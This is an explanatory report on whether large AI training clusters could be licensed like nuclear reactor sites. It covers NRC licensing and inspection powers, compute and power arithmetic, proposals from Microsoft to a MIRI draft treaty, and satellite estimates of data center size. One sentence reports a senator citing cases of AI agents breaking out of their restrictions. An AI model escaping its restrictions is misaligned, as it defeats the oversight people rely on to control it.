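# Licensing large AI training clusters as if they were nuclear reactor sites

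## What does a reactor license attach to, and what does AI training need?

Under facility licensing for artificial intelligence (AI), anyone who wants to build or operate a very large AI data center would need a facility license from the government for that particular site. The license would carry conditions that officials could check and enforce. An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, that holds specialized AI chips with their power and cooling. Developers train their most capable models in the largest ones.

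Some proposals would license large AI training clusters the way nuclear reactors are licensed. In the United States, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides who may build a power reactor, where, and on what terms. A reactor stays in one place, inspectors can inspect it every day, and the NRC can order its owner to shut it down. How much of this would carry over to AI depends on what a reactor license attaches to and what a developer physically needs to train a model.

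### The licensed thing is a machine

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (*42 USC Sections 2133-2142*) makes it unlawful to manufacture, acquire, possess, use, import or export a "utilization facility" without a license. Federal regulations define a utilization facility as any nuclear reactor except one that mainly makes plutonium or uranium-233, plus a single accelerator-driven device identified by its docket number (eCFR, *§ 50.2 Definitions*). They classify plutonium-making reactors as "production facilities", along with plants that separate isotopes or process irradiated material. The Energy Department's definition (*Utilization Facility*) covers equipment that can use nuclear material in amounts that matter for national security, or in ways that affect public health and safety.

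The NRC can count an important component as a utilization facility in its own right, but so far the general definition includes no components. A pressure vessel on a factory floor is therefore not a utilization facility. A regulator of AI would likewise have to decide whether to count chips as facilities.

The definition also has no minimum size. A reactor is an apparatus that sustains fission "in a self-supporting chain reaction", and even small research reactors need a license. The licensing requirement therefore depends on a physical difference, whether the chain reaction sustains itself. No similar difference separates large computing clusters from small ones, since 10,000 chips do the same kind of work as 1,000, only faster. Lawmakers would have to pick a compute threshold, an amount of computation or computing capacity above which a legal duty applies.

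### Permission to build and permission to run

A company can get a reactor license by two routes, each named for its part of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The older route, Part 50, requires a construction permit first and an operating license later. According to *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, a guide from the Washington think tank Third Way, 98% of the plants now operating in the United States were licensed this way.

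The NRC's 2020 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the steps in licensing a reactor. The company files a Safety Analysis Report describing the proposed reactor and site and analyzing hypothetical accidents. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review and hold a public meeting near the site. They then examine the surrounding population and geology, the plant's design, how it should respond to accidents, its radioactive discharges, its emergency plans, and whether the company is technically competent to run it. A separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the commissioners its own opinion. The staff also write an environmental impact statement. The Atomic Energy Act requires a public hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, and members of the public may petition to take part as full parties.

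When the design is final, the company files again, this time with its operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee must review the plant a second time before the NRC can allow it to run. The NRC holds a hearing at this stage only if someone whose interests the license might affect asks for one.

Part 52, which the NRC created in 1989, merges the two steps into a combined license. The applicant must specify in advance the inspections, tests and analyses it will perform and the results that will count as a pass. The NRC authorizes operation only after verifying that the finished plant has met those criteria, so a company can hold a combined license and not yet be allowed to load fuel. Georgia's Vogtle Units 3 and 4 were licensed this way.

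Part 52 also lets a company settle questions about a site before choosing a reactor. To get an early site permit, the company submits the site's boundaries, the number and power of the plants it is considering, their maximum discharges, and its emergency plans. A later application for a combined license can rely on that permit without reopening the issues it resolved.

This procedure, which AI regulators might borrow, is changing fast. Congress told the NRC to speed up in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and President Trump did the same in Executive Order 14300. Contested hearings often took years. Under an October 2026 rule, most should finish in about a year, partly because they will run alongside the staff's technical review instead of after it (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November the agency narrowed the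 advisory committee's reviews to novel designs and other safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

On July 1 the NRC (2026) also proposed what it called its most comprehensive update of plant licensing in decades. Builders could begin some site work under a general license once the agency had docketed their application, early site permits would no longer expire, and license renewals would double in length to 40 years. *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives December as the expected date of the final rule. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency proposed further changes in September, including cuts to routine reporting and recordkeeping. The October hearing rule, at least, does not change the standards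 for a license. An AI regulator could copy those standards, and the powers behind them, without copying the old timetable.

### The ground around the reactor

Part 100 governs where a reactor may be built. Every site needs an exclusion area around the reactor, where the license holder has authority over all activity and can remove people and property. Normally nobody may live there. A highway or railroad may cross it if someone can control the traffic in an emergency. A low population zone surrounds the exclusion area, with few enough residents that protective measures such as evacuation or shelter would probably work in a serious accident.

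eCFR's *Evaluation Factors for Stationary Power Reactor Site Applications* adds a rule about distance. The nearest population center must lie at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of the low population zone. If the zone reaches three miles out, the population center has to be at least four miles away. Applicants also investigate earthquakes, floods and weather, and hazards nearby such as airports, dams and chemical plants. They have to show that the site allows adequate security, and identify anything about it that would get in the way of an emergency plan.

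Nearly all of the reactor siting rules in Part 100 follow from how a reactor accident does harm. Radioactive material escapes at one point and spreads outward, so distance protects people. Distance doesn't protect people from someone who misuses an AI model over the internet, so an AI license could probably drop most of those rules but keep the security plan.

### Inspectors and orders

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed its own staff at nuclear plants. According to the NRC, each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors, and the agency employs about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers whether anything worries them. They usually live nearby, but the agency discourages them from socializing with plant employees and reassigns them after seven years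 at most. A regulation that the NRC treats as the legal basis for its inspections requires license holders to give inspectors unfettered access and the equipment and support they need.

Under eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the Commission may start a proceeding to modify, suspend or revoke a license by serving an order on the holder. The order can rest on a violation or on "potentially hazardous conditions", in FindLaw's text, so the agency can act before anyone has broken a rule. NRC's *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* lists grounds for revocation that include a material false statement in the application and conditions revealed by an inspection. FindLaw's text of the same regulation also lists any failure to observe the Act, the license or an order.

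Speed matters here as much as breadth. The NRC can make an order effective immediately, so that the company must comply first and challenge it afterwards. It used this power in March 1987, when it ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The company did not restart the plant until 1989. NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*, a proposed rule from 1990, concerned how quickly a company could challenge such an order.

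### Why a license can hold a reactor

At a nuclear power plant, the hazard, the equipment that controls it and the operators are all on one site. The hazard is the radioactive material in the core and the spent fuel pool. An inspector on site can look at everything, and a company ordered to shut down the reactor can't switch on a copy somewhere else. Electricity normally leaves the plant, but it carries none of the hazard with it. Spent fuel may eventually leave too, in heavy shielded casks that are hard to overlook.

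Reactors are also expensive and slow to build. The NRC issued the licenses for Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in February 2012. The units entered commercial service in July 2023 and April 2024, at a combined cost of more than $30 billion. A project that large is hard to hide from a regulator, and the regulator can spend a year or two reviewing an application without necessarily missing anything. The owner has invested so much that the threat of a suspended license gives it a strong reason to comply.

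### What happens in a training run

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Developers store the weights as files, which anyone with access can copy. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values, feeds in a batch of text, has the model predict each next fragment, measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer then repeats this with another batch. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model's weights, so the term also covers later rounds of training on an existing model.

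The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures how much computation a run takes, while FLOP per second measures how fast a cluster works. A law that used one in place of the other would regulate the wrong thing, because a slow cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

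For a standard language model a simple rule gives the total. Each weight takes part in about six operations for every fragment of text (a "token") in the training data, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. So:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because the company published the details. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure.

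Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip that can perform almost 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. In practice, chips never reach their top speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. Meta's ran at about 40% of it. At that rate, all 16,384 chips together performed roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and would need about 68 days of uninterrupted running to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But in one 54-day stretch, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them from faulty hardware. Developers save the weights at intervals to avoid losing progress when this happens, so usable copies of a model exist well before its training ends.

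Nvidia and its competitors keep releasing faster chips, so analysts convert mixed collections into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. A chip that computes two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. A cluster of 16,000 H100-equivalents in one hall can do things that the same number spread over a hundred offices can't easily do.

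The links between chips matter because the chips must combine their work throughout training. Each chip works on its own share of a batch or its own slice of the model, and at every step they must all exchange and combine their corrections before any can continue. In Meta's case, a step came about every five seconds. Each chip can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second inside a server of eight H100s, but at about 50 gigabytes per second between servers in Meta's cluster. A training cluster is a set of AI chips connected closely enough to work on one training run, and the simplest way to connect them is to put them in the same building or in neighboring ones.

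Large AI training clusters also need a great deal of electricity. The standard measure is IT power, the electrical capacity in megawatts available to a data center's computing hardware, excluding cooling. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so Meta's run would have needed 2,048 such servers and roughly 21 megawatts of IT power. Nearly all of that energy turns into heat that pumps and fans must carry away. The largest data centers of 2026 need many times more power, on the scale of a reactor's output.

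### What comes out

Training leaves the developer with a file of model weights. At two bytes per weight, the file for Llama 3.1 405B is about 810 gigabytes. It fits on a single hard drive and takes about 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

Inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers or actions, is a far smaller job than training. It takes about two operations per weight for each token, or some 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for this model. Meta also published a compressed version that runs on a single server of eight H100s, whereas training took two thousand such servers. Serving millions of users at once still requires a large data center, and the same chips can usually do both jobs. The boundary between training and inference has also blurred, because developers now train models partly by running them on problems over and over and reinforcing the attempts that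 succeed.

During a training run, the cluster is much like a reactor. It is a large, costly installation in one place, and an official could stop the work by cutting its power. The resemblance is weaker after the run, because the weights can be copied elsewhere. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for download, and closing the data center that produced them would not remove the copies people have already made. Most leading developers keep their weights private, but a thief or a careless employee could make them public.

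The Atomic Energy Act's other class of facility, the production facility, may be a closer match for a training cluster, because the concern in both cases is what the facility makes. But a thief has to physically remove plutonium, which leaves the owner with less, whereas model weights can be copied as a file while the original stays in place. It is therefore unclear whether a training cluster is comparable to a reactor.

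## Who has proposed licensing or restricting AI data centers, and what would the rules cover?

In May 2023 Microsoft, one of the world's largest owners of data centers, proposed that governments start licensing them. Its plan is still the closest of the well-known proposals to a facility license. Some have since proposed weaker rules, such as a duty to report the locations of large clusters to the government. Others want much stronger ones, including a halt to construction and a treaty to monitor almost every AI cluster in the world. The proposals differ in what they would cover, what would trigger them, who would have to comply, and what officials could then do.

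### Microsoft's licensed data centers

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Congress in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable AI models. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint published the following week, endorsed the idea, along with a new agency to carry it out. Microsoft also argued that enforcing model licenses effectively would require licensing the data centers too.

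Under the model license, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, let internal and external experts test the model, and pass several checkpoints along the way. The data center license would support the model license by having operators help the regulator find out whether developers had the permissions they needed.

Microsoft's proposed license would cover data centers that handle "highly capable" models and those running AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. It is unclear whether the license would also cover training. The sentence that introduces it refers to data centers used for "the testing or deployment of these models", but a chart a few pages earlier shows a license for "training and deployment". Microsoft probably meant to include training, since it also wanted operators to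 report large training runs, but a statute would need to specify this.

Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold for models, without giving a number, and soon replacing it with a test of what a model can do, because better algorithms would make the amount of computation a poor guide. A capability test is especially awkward for a facility license, because an operator has to find out whether it needs a license before construction begins, and nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it.

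The data center's operator would hold the license. That could be a cloud company, a developer with its own buildings, or a utility running its own AI systems. Microsoft wrote that an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture" to qualify, and possibly comply with export controls. Safety architecture seems to mean mainly that the operator can stop an AI system that controls infrastructure if the system's own safeguards fail.

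The customer checks come from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Developers would have to check that their data center was licensed, and in some sensitive cases the data center operator would have to know who was using the model. Microsoft also raised the possibility that operators should report "substantial uses of compute that are consistent with large training runs" to a regulator, which could then investigate.

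The reporting duty is probably the most useful part of the plan for a regulator worried about training, because a developer who skipped the model license would still need thousands of chips from somebody. A developer that owns its data center would be reporting on itself, so the duty works less well in that case.

Microsoft compared the scheme to the licensing of telecommunications networks, not reactors. Its description of the license includes no resident inspectors and no power to close a site. It also referred to licensing both the "providers" of data centers and the data centers themselves, so it's unclear whether a company would need a single license or one for each site. The NRC licenses each reactor individually, even when reactors stand side by side.

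Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome. It had built a system with more than 10,000 AI chips near Des Moines, Iowa, exclusively for OpenAI, and a company of its size can pay for compliance more easily than a new competitor can. Microsoft anticipated this concern, writing that developers would have several licensed vendors and could run their own data centers if they met the standards. This arrangement helps large developers more than small ones, but the security conditions are still sensible.

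OpenAI's *Governance of Superintelligence*, a post published the same month by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The new agency would inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing resources. Two years later, Altman told a Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for the American lead.

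Altman's position seems to have shifted again since then. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, September 2026) lists him among the technology leaders whose calls for greater government oversight President Trump had resisted, though greater oversight need not mean a license. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained at the 2025 Senate hearing about slow federal permits for data centers, and it is unclear whether the company would still accept the license it designed.

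### Telling the government where the clusters are

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, created a much lighter duty. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and computing power to the Commerce Department. The order's interim definition covered machines in a single data center, connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

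The order's threshold was about 100,000 H100s, or some 125 megawatts of IT power, when measured in the usual training format. But the order also counted integer operations, and an H100 performs 8-bit ones about twice as fast, so 50,000 chips would have been enough. Even that is three times the size of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B.

Companies also had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total. The cluster rule alone would not have covered some of these, because a cluster of just under 100,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about 29 days if it ran at 40% of its top speed, as Meta's did.

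President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters, but it gave officials no power to refuse a cluster, attach conditions to it or shut it down. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

A U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616 (*Preserving American Dominance*), used the same threshold. It defined a "covered data center" as co-located machines with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations, and it would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

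The power to require reports is modest, but a licensing agency would need it first. Unlike the NRC, which has never had to search for its reactors, a new AI regulator would have to find the many data centers already in use.

### Approval before a training run

Two academic proposals would let a regulator refuse approval. Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI begins with national rules based on amounts of computation. Developers planning very large training runs would have to assess the risks and get approval before starting. Data centers would report how customers were using them and undergo audits. Developers would have to pass another check before releasing a model.

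Belfield would connect these national systems through an international agency modeled on the IAEA. Countries without a certified regulatory system would lose the right to import advanced chips. The proposal therefore borrows more from nuclear non-proliferation than from reactor licensing. Belfield would use data centers mostly as a source of evidence about training runs.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval scheme for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need the regulator's approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Salvador bases the scheme on those of the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, which require companies to show through tests that a drug or an aircraft is safe.

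Salvador's two gates are a little like the NRC's older two-step procedure. At the first step of each, the regulator has to judge a plan because the plant or model doesn't exist yet. But the NRC judges a plan for a machine whose physics engineers understand well, and it can compare the finished plant with the drawings. A regulator at Salvador's first gate would have to judge a forecast of what a model will be able to do.

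Salvador counts deployment without permission among the main difficulties, along with deciding what standards a model must meet before deployment and running experiments reliable enough to test whether it meets them. Developers could also train models without permission, and project approval would not by itself reveal a project that nobody submitted. Regulators would need some form of data center reporting, like Belfield's or Microsoft's, to find such projects.

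### A halt to construction

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed other laws. It is not a licensing bill, because nobody could apply for permission under it. But a facility license would also have to define an AI data center, and this bill's definition is detailed enough to test.

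The definition covers buildings, equipment and other stationary items, such as server racks, on "a single site or on contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". The same entity, or entities under common control, must own or operate them. The building can have one occupant or many, so a landlord who rents space to dozens of small AI companies could own an AI data center.

There are then two alternative triggers, one based on use and one on design. A data center meets the use trigger if it serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It meets the design trigger, whatever its use, if it has a maximum power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts.

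The use trigger covers inference as well as training, but the bill does not define "at scale", so a judge might apply it to 1,000 chips or to 100,000. The design trigger is much more precise. An official could check it by reading electrical drawings and walking through the building, without learning anything about the software. Twenty megawatts is roughly the IT power of the Llama cluster, and about a sixth of what a cluster at the executive order's threshold would need.

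The design trigger would also cover facilities that have little to do with AI, such as large bitcoin mines that submerge their machines in liquid and some scientific supercomputers. But a builder could keep a data center of any size outside the design trigger by putting a single 10-kilowatt server in each rack and cooling the hall with air. The use trigger is meant to cover that builder, provided a court agrees that the operation is "at scale". Chips also do more work per watt with each generation, so the computing power that fits under 20 megawatts will keep growing.

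The hardest words to interpret are "otherwise connected". A company could have ten 15-megawatt buildings around a city, linked by its own optical fiber. These would be one 150-megawatt data center if fiber counts as a connection, but ten separate buildings, each below the power threshold, if only physical closeness counts. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it, and "contiguous" and "adjacent" both describe neighboring land, so the narrower reading seems more likely. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, refers to "connected facilities", which doesn't resolve the question.

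The wording matters for a developer who deliberately builds small data centers, but it hardly affects the very largest companies, whose campuses are each far above 20 megawatts. A licensing law could avoid the problem by specifying the kind of connection it means, as the executive order did with its 100-gigabit links.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, no work on AI data centers could "commence or proceed" once the act took effect, so half-finished projects would stop too. Work could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release and ensuring that the economic gains from AI benefit workers. The laws would also have to prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or taking government subsidies, and require them to create union jobs. Affected communities would gain the power to approve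 or reject new data centers, a power that a reactor's neighbors do not have.

The bill also requires a law that expressly ends the moratorium, so in practice Congress would decide when the conditions had been met. Without that requirement, opponents could keep arguing about whether a law was enough to "ensure" such broad aims as AI's gains reaching workers.

The Energy Department would enforce these rules. It could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect data centers, including those already in operation, and make future permits depend on compliance. It would have to publish information every quarter on water, energy, emissions, noise, wages, jobs, financing and similar topics. The required information doesn't include the number of chips, the computing capacity or the models in training, so an inspector could fulfill this mandate without recording even the largest training run in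 the country.

The bill also does not restrict what happens inside existing data centers. A developer could keep training larger models on the chips it already had, although replacing them with better ones might count as an upgrade. The bill sets no fines or prison terms for violating the moratorium. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. This ban is separate from the export licenses that the United States already requires for some foreign data centers.

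LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and shows that it has not moved beyond the Senate Commerce Committee. The U.S. House's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), H.R. 9442, followed in June with support from several Democrats, including James McGovern and Rashida Tlaib. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

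### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders's next bill regulates AI systems instead of construction. His office announced it on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, citing recent cases in which AI agents had broken out of their restrictions. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

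*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause work on "advanced" AI as well, until a new cabinet-level department had rules in place.

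*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) puts the threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁵ training operations. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took almost four times that. The pause would begin immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Cappelletti reports that advanced systems would also need federal approval before deployment.

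A charter is a kind of license, but the company would hold it, and it would not be tied to a particular building. The bill resembles the state laws on frontier developers in this respect, as well as the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in 2026. The sponsors' summary does not mention permits for data centers or a right to enter them. According to the summary, the department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would include training. To do that, officials would probably need some access to the data centers, or at least to their records.

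A separate part of the bill has no compute threshold. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), this part would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that this would outlaw the leading models already in use. The sponsors' own statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" supports that argument.

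That reading seems fair, and the word "possess" would extend the ban well beyond training. A cloud company that stored the weights of such a model for a customer might possess the system, even if it had no part in training it. For data center operators, this could be stricter than many facility licenses, since no application or inspection would make the storage lawful.

The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and what Sanders and Casar call a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their comparison is therefore to weapons, which the law forbids private companies to make, rather than to the reactors it lets them run under supervision.

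Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will also lapse in January if it hasn't passed by then. Reason reports that Casar wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and that he hopes for some Republican votes.

### A treaty with a very low threshold

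Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would allow clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in facilities that the treaty's inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as one dense rack in the moratorium bill, whose power threshold is a thousand times higher.

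MIRI set the limit at only 16 H100s because it wants to stop training that most other proposals would allow. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster below the limit could therefore do some training that is meant to be monitored under the treaty, but a forbidden run would take so long that few people would try.

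The treaty would place its main duties on governments, which would have to find the chips on their territory, move them into declared facilities and let inspectors verify what the chips were doing. Inspectors could also investigate suspected secret sites. In some respects this is closer to how the NRC regulates reactors than anything in Microsoft's plan, because the rule would apply to a known site and outsiders would check it continually.

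Inspection would be difficult because so many places could hold the chips. A university department or a small company could buy sixteen chips and fit them in a closet. The NRC can station inspectors at every nuclear plant because there are only a few dozen. To reduce the number of sites, the treaty would consolidate chips into fewer, larger facilities, which would mean removing them from many existing ones. No government has adopted the draft.

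### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it covers | Trigger | Who must comply | What officials could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Data centers for highly capable models or for AI that controls critical infrastructure | Model threshold, first by compute and later by capability; no number | Data center operators | Grant licenses, receive reports, investigate large training runs | Company proposal; current support unclear |
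| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Clusters in a single data center | 10²⁰ operations per second, with links over 100 gigabits per second | Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing one | Collect reports | Revoked January 2025 |
| Belfield, 2025 | Very large training runs and the data centers behind them | Amount of computation | Developers and data centers | Approve runs in advance, audit data centers | Academic proposal |
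| Salvador, 2024 | The largest AI projects | Large-scale training, then deployment | Developers | Approve or refuse at each gate | Academic proposal |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, 2026 | Construction and upgrades on one site or connected sites | AI use at scale, or over 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling | Owners, operators and builders | Inspect, issue subpoenas, condition future permits; no power to grant exceptions | In committee |
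| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Advanced AI, superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | 10²⁵ operations for the pause; capabilities for the bans | Companies and individuals | Charter companies, approve deployment, monitor systems | Introduced; long odds |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | AI clusters worldwide | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Governments, and through them chip owners | Monitor facilities, verify use, inspect suspected sites | Draft; no government has adopted it |

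## Are the largest clusters fixed, visible and few?

A facility license is of little use unless officials can find the data centers that need one, measure them, and stop anyone from building others unnoticed. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make computing power possible to govern. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. And a few companies dominate its supply chain. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low on both detectability and quantifiability, which is a good reason to regulate the data centers where developers make them.

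This argument dates from February 2024. It needs checking against newer figures, because the largest known AI data center of late 2026 has about 18 times the computing power of the largest one in August 2024.

### The largest sites

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. It counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and stand close together, usually within 10 kilometers, whether or not a network connects them. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the five largest:

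| Data center | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

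The ranking of the largest sites changes often. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, lists Colossus 2 second, at about 946 MW. The largest planned site it lists is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

If all the chips at Colossus 2 worked together at the 40% efficiency that Meta achieved, they could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about 18 hours, while Meta's cluster would have needed 68 days. But a site this large may run many jobs at once.

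According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (about 2.3 times a year). The record for computing power has grown faster, doubling every seven months (about 3.3 times a year), because newer chips do more work per watt. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which tracks AI data centers with its own satellite images, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that their total capacity more than tripled in 18 months. That is close to the 3.5 times that a ten-month doubling would produce.

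### Measuring a data center from outside

Epoch AI publishes its method for finding data centers in enough detail for others to follow. The search usually starts with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database. In one case, analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

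The analysts then estimate the building's power from its cooling, because a building can't run many more chips than its equipment can cool. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, turns these measurements into a cooling capacity. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

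The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the standard industry conversion.

Permits can also help estimate a data center's peak power demand. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center with diesel backup normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators the company wants. Companies often buy enough backup to cover the site's peak demand, but this is becoming less common at the largest sites.

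A third method starts from the chips, when a company has disclosed how many it installed:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor covers other computing equipment. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can seldom use it. More often, its analysts start with the IT power from the cooling model, guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier, and divide to get the number of chips.

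Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 1,000 MW would then probably have between 710 and 1,400 MW, so New Carlisle could still be larger than Colossus 2. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. But they had tuned the model partly on those same cases, so errors could well be larger at other sites.

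They have also made at least one big mistake. They took the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building is also hard to assess, because it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

Errors of this size hardly matter in judging whether a 1,000 MW campus exceeds a 20 MW threshold. For a site close to the threshold, an official would have to go inside and check.

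Satellite images can also reveal inaccurate company announcements. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists compared announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. The builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

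At the first Colossus site in Memphis, local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The aerial photographs revealed the extra turbines without a resident inspector, but the photographers already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images good for tracking construction but poor for finding unreported data centers.

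### Huawei's site at Horinger

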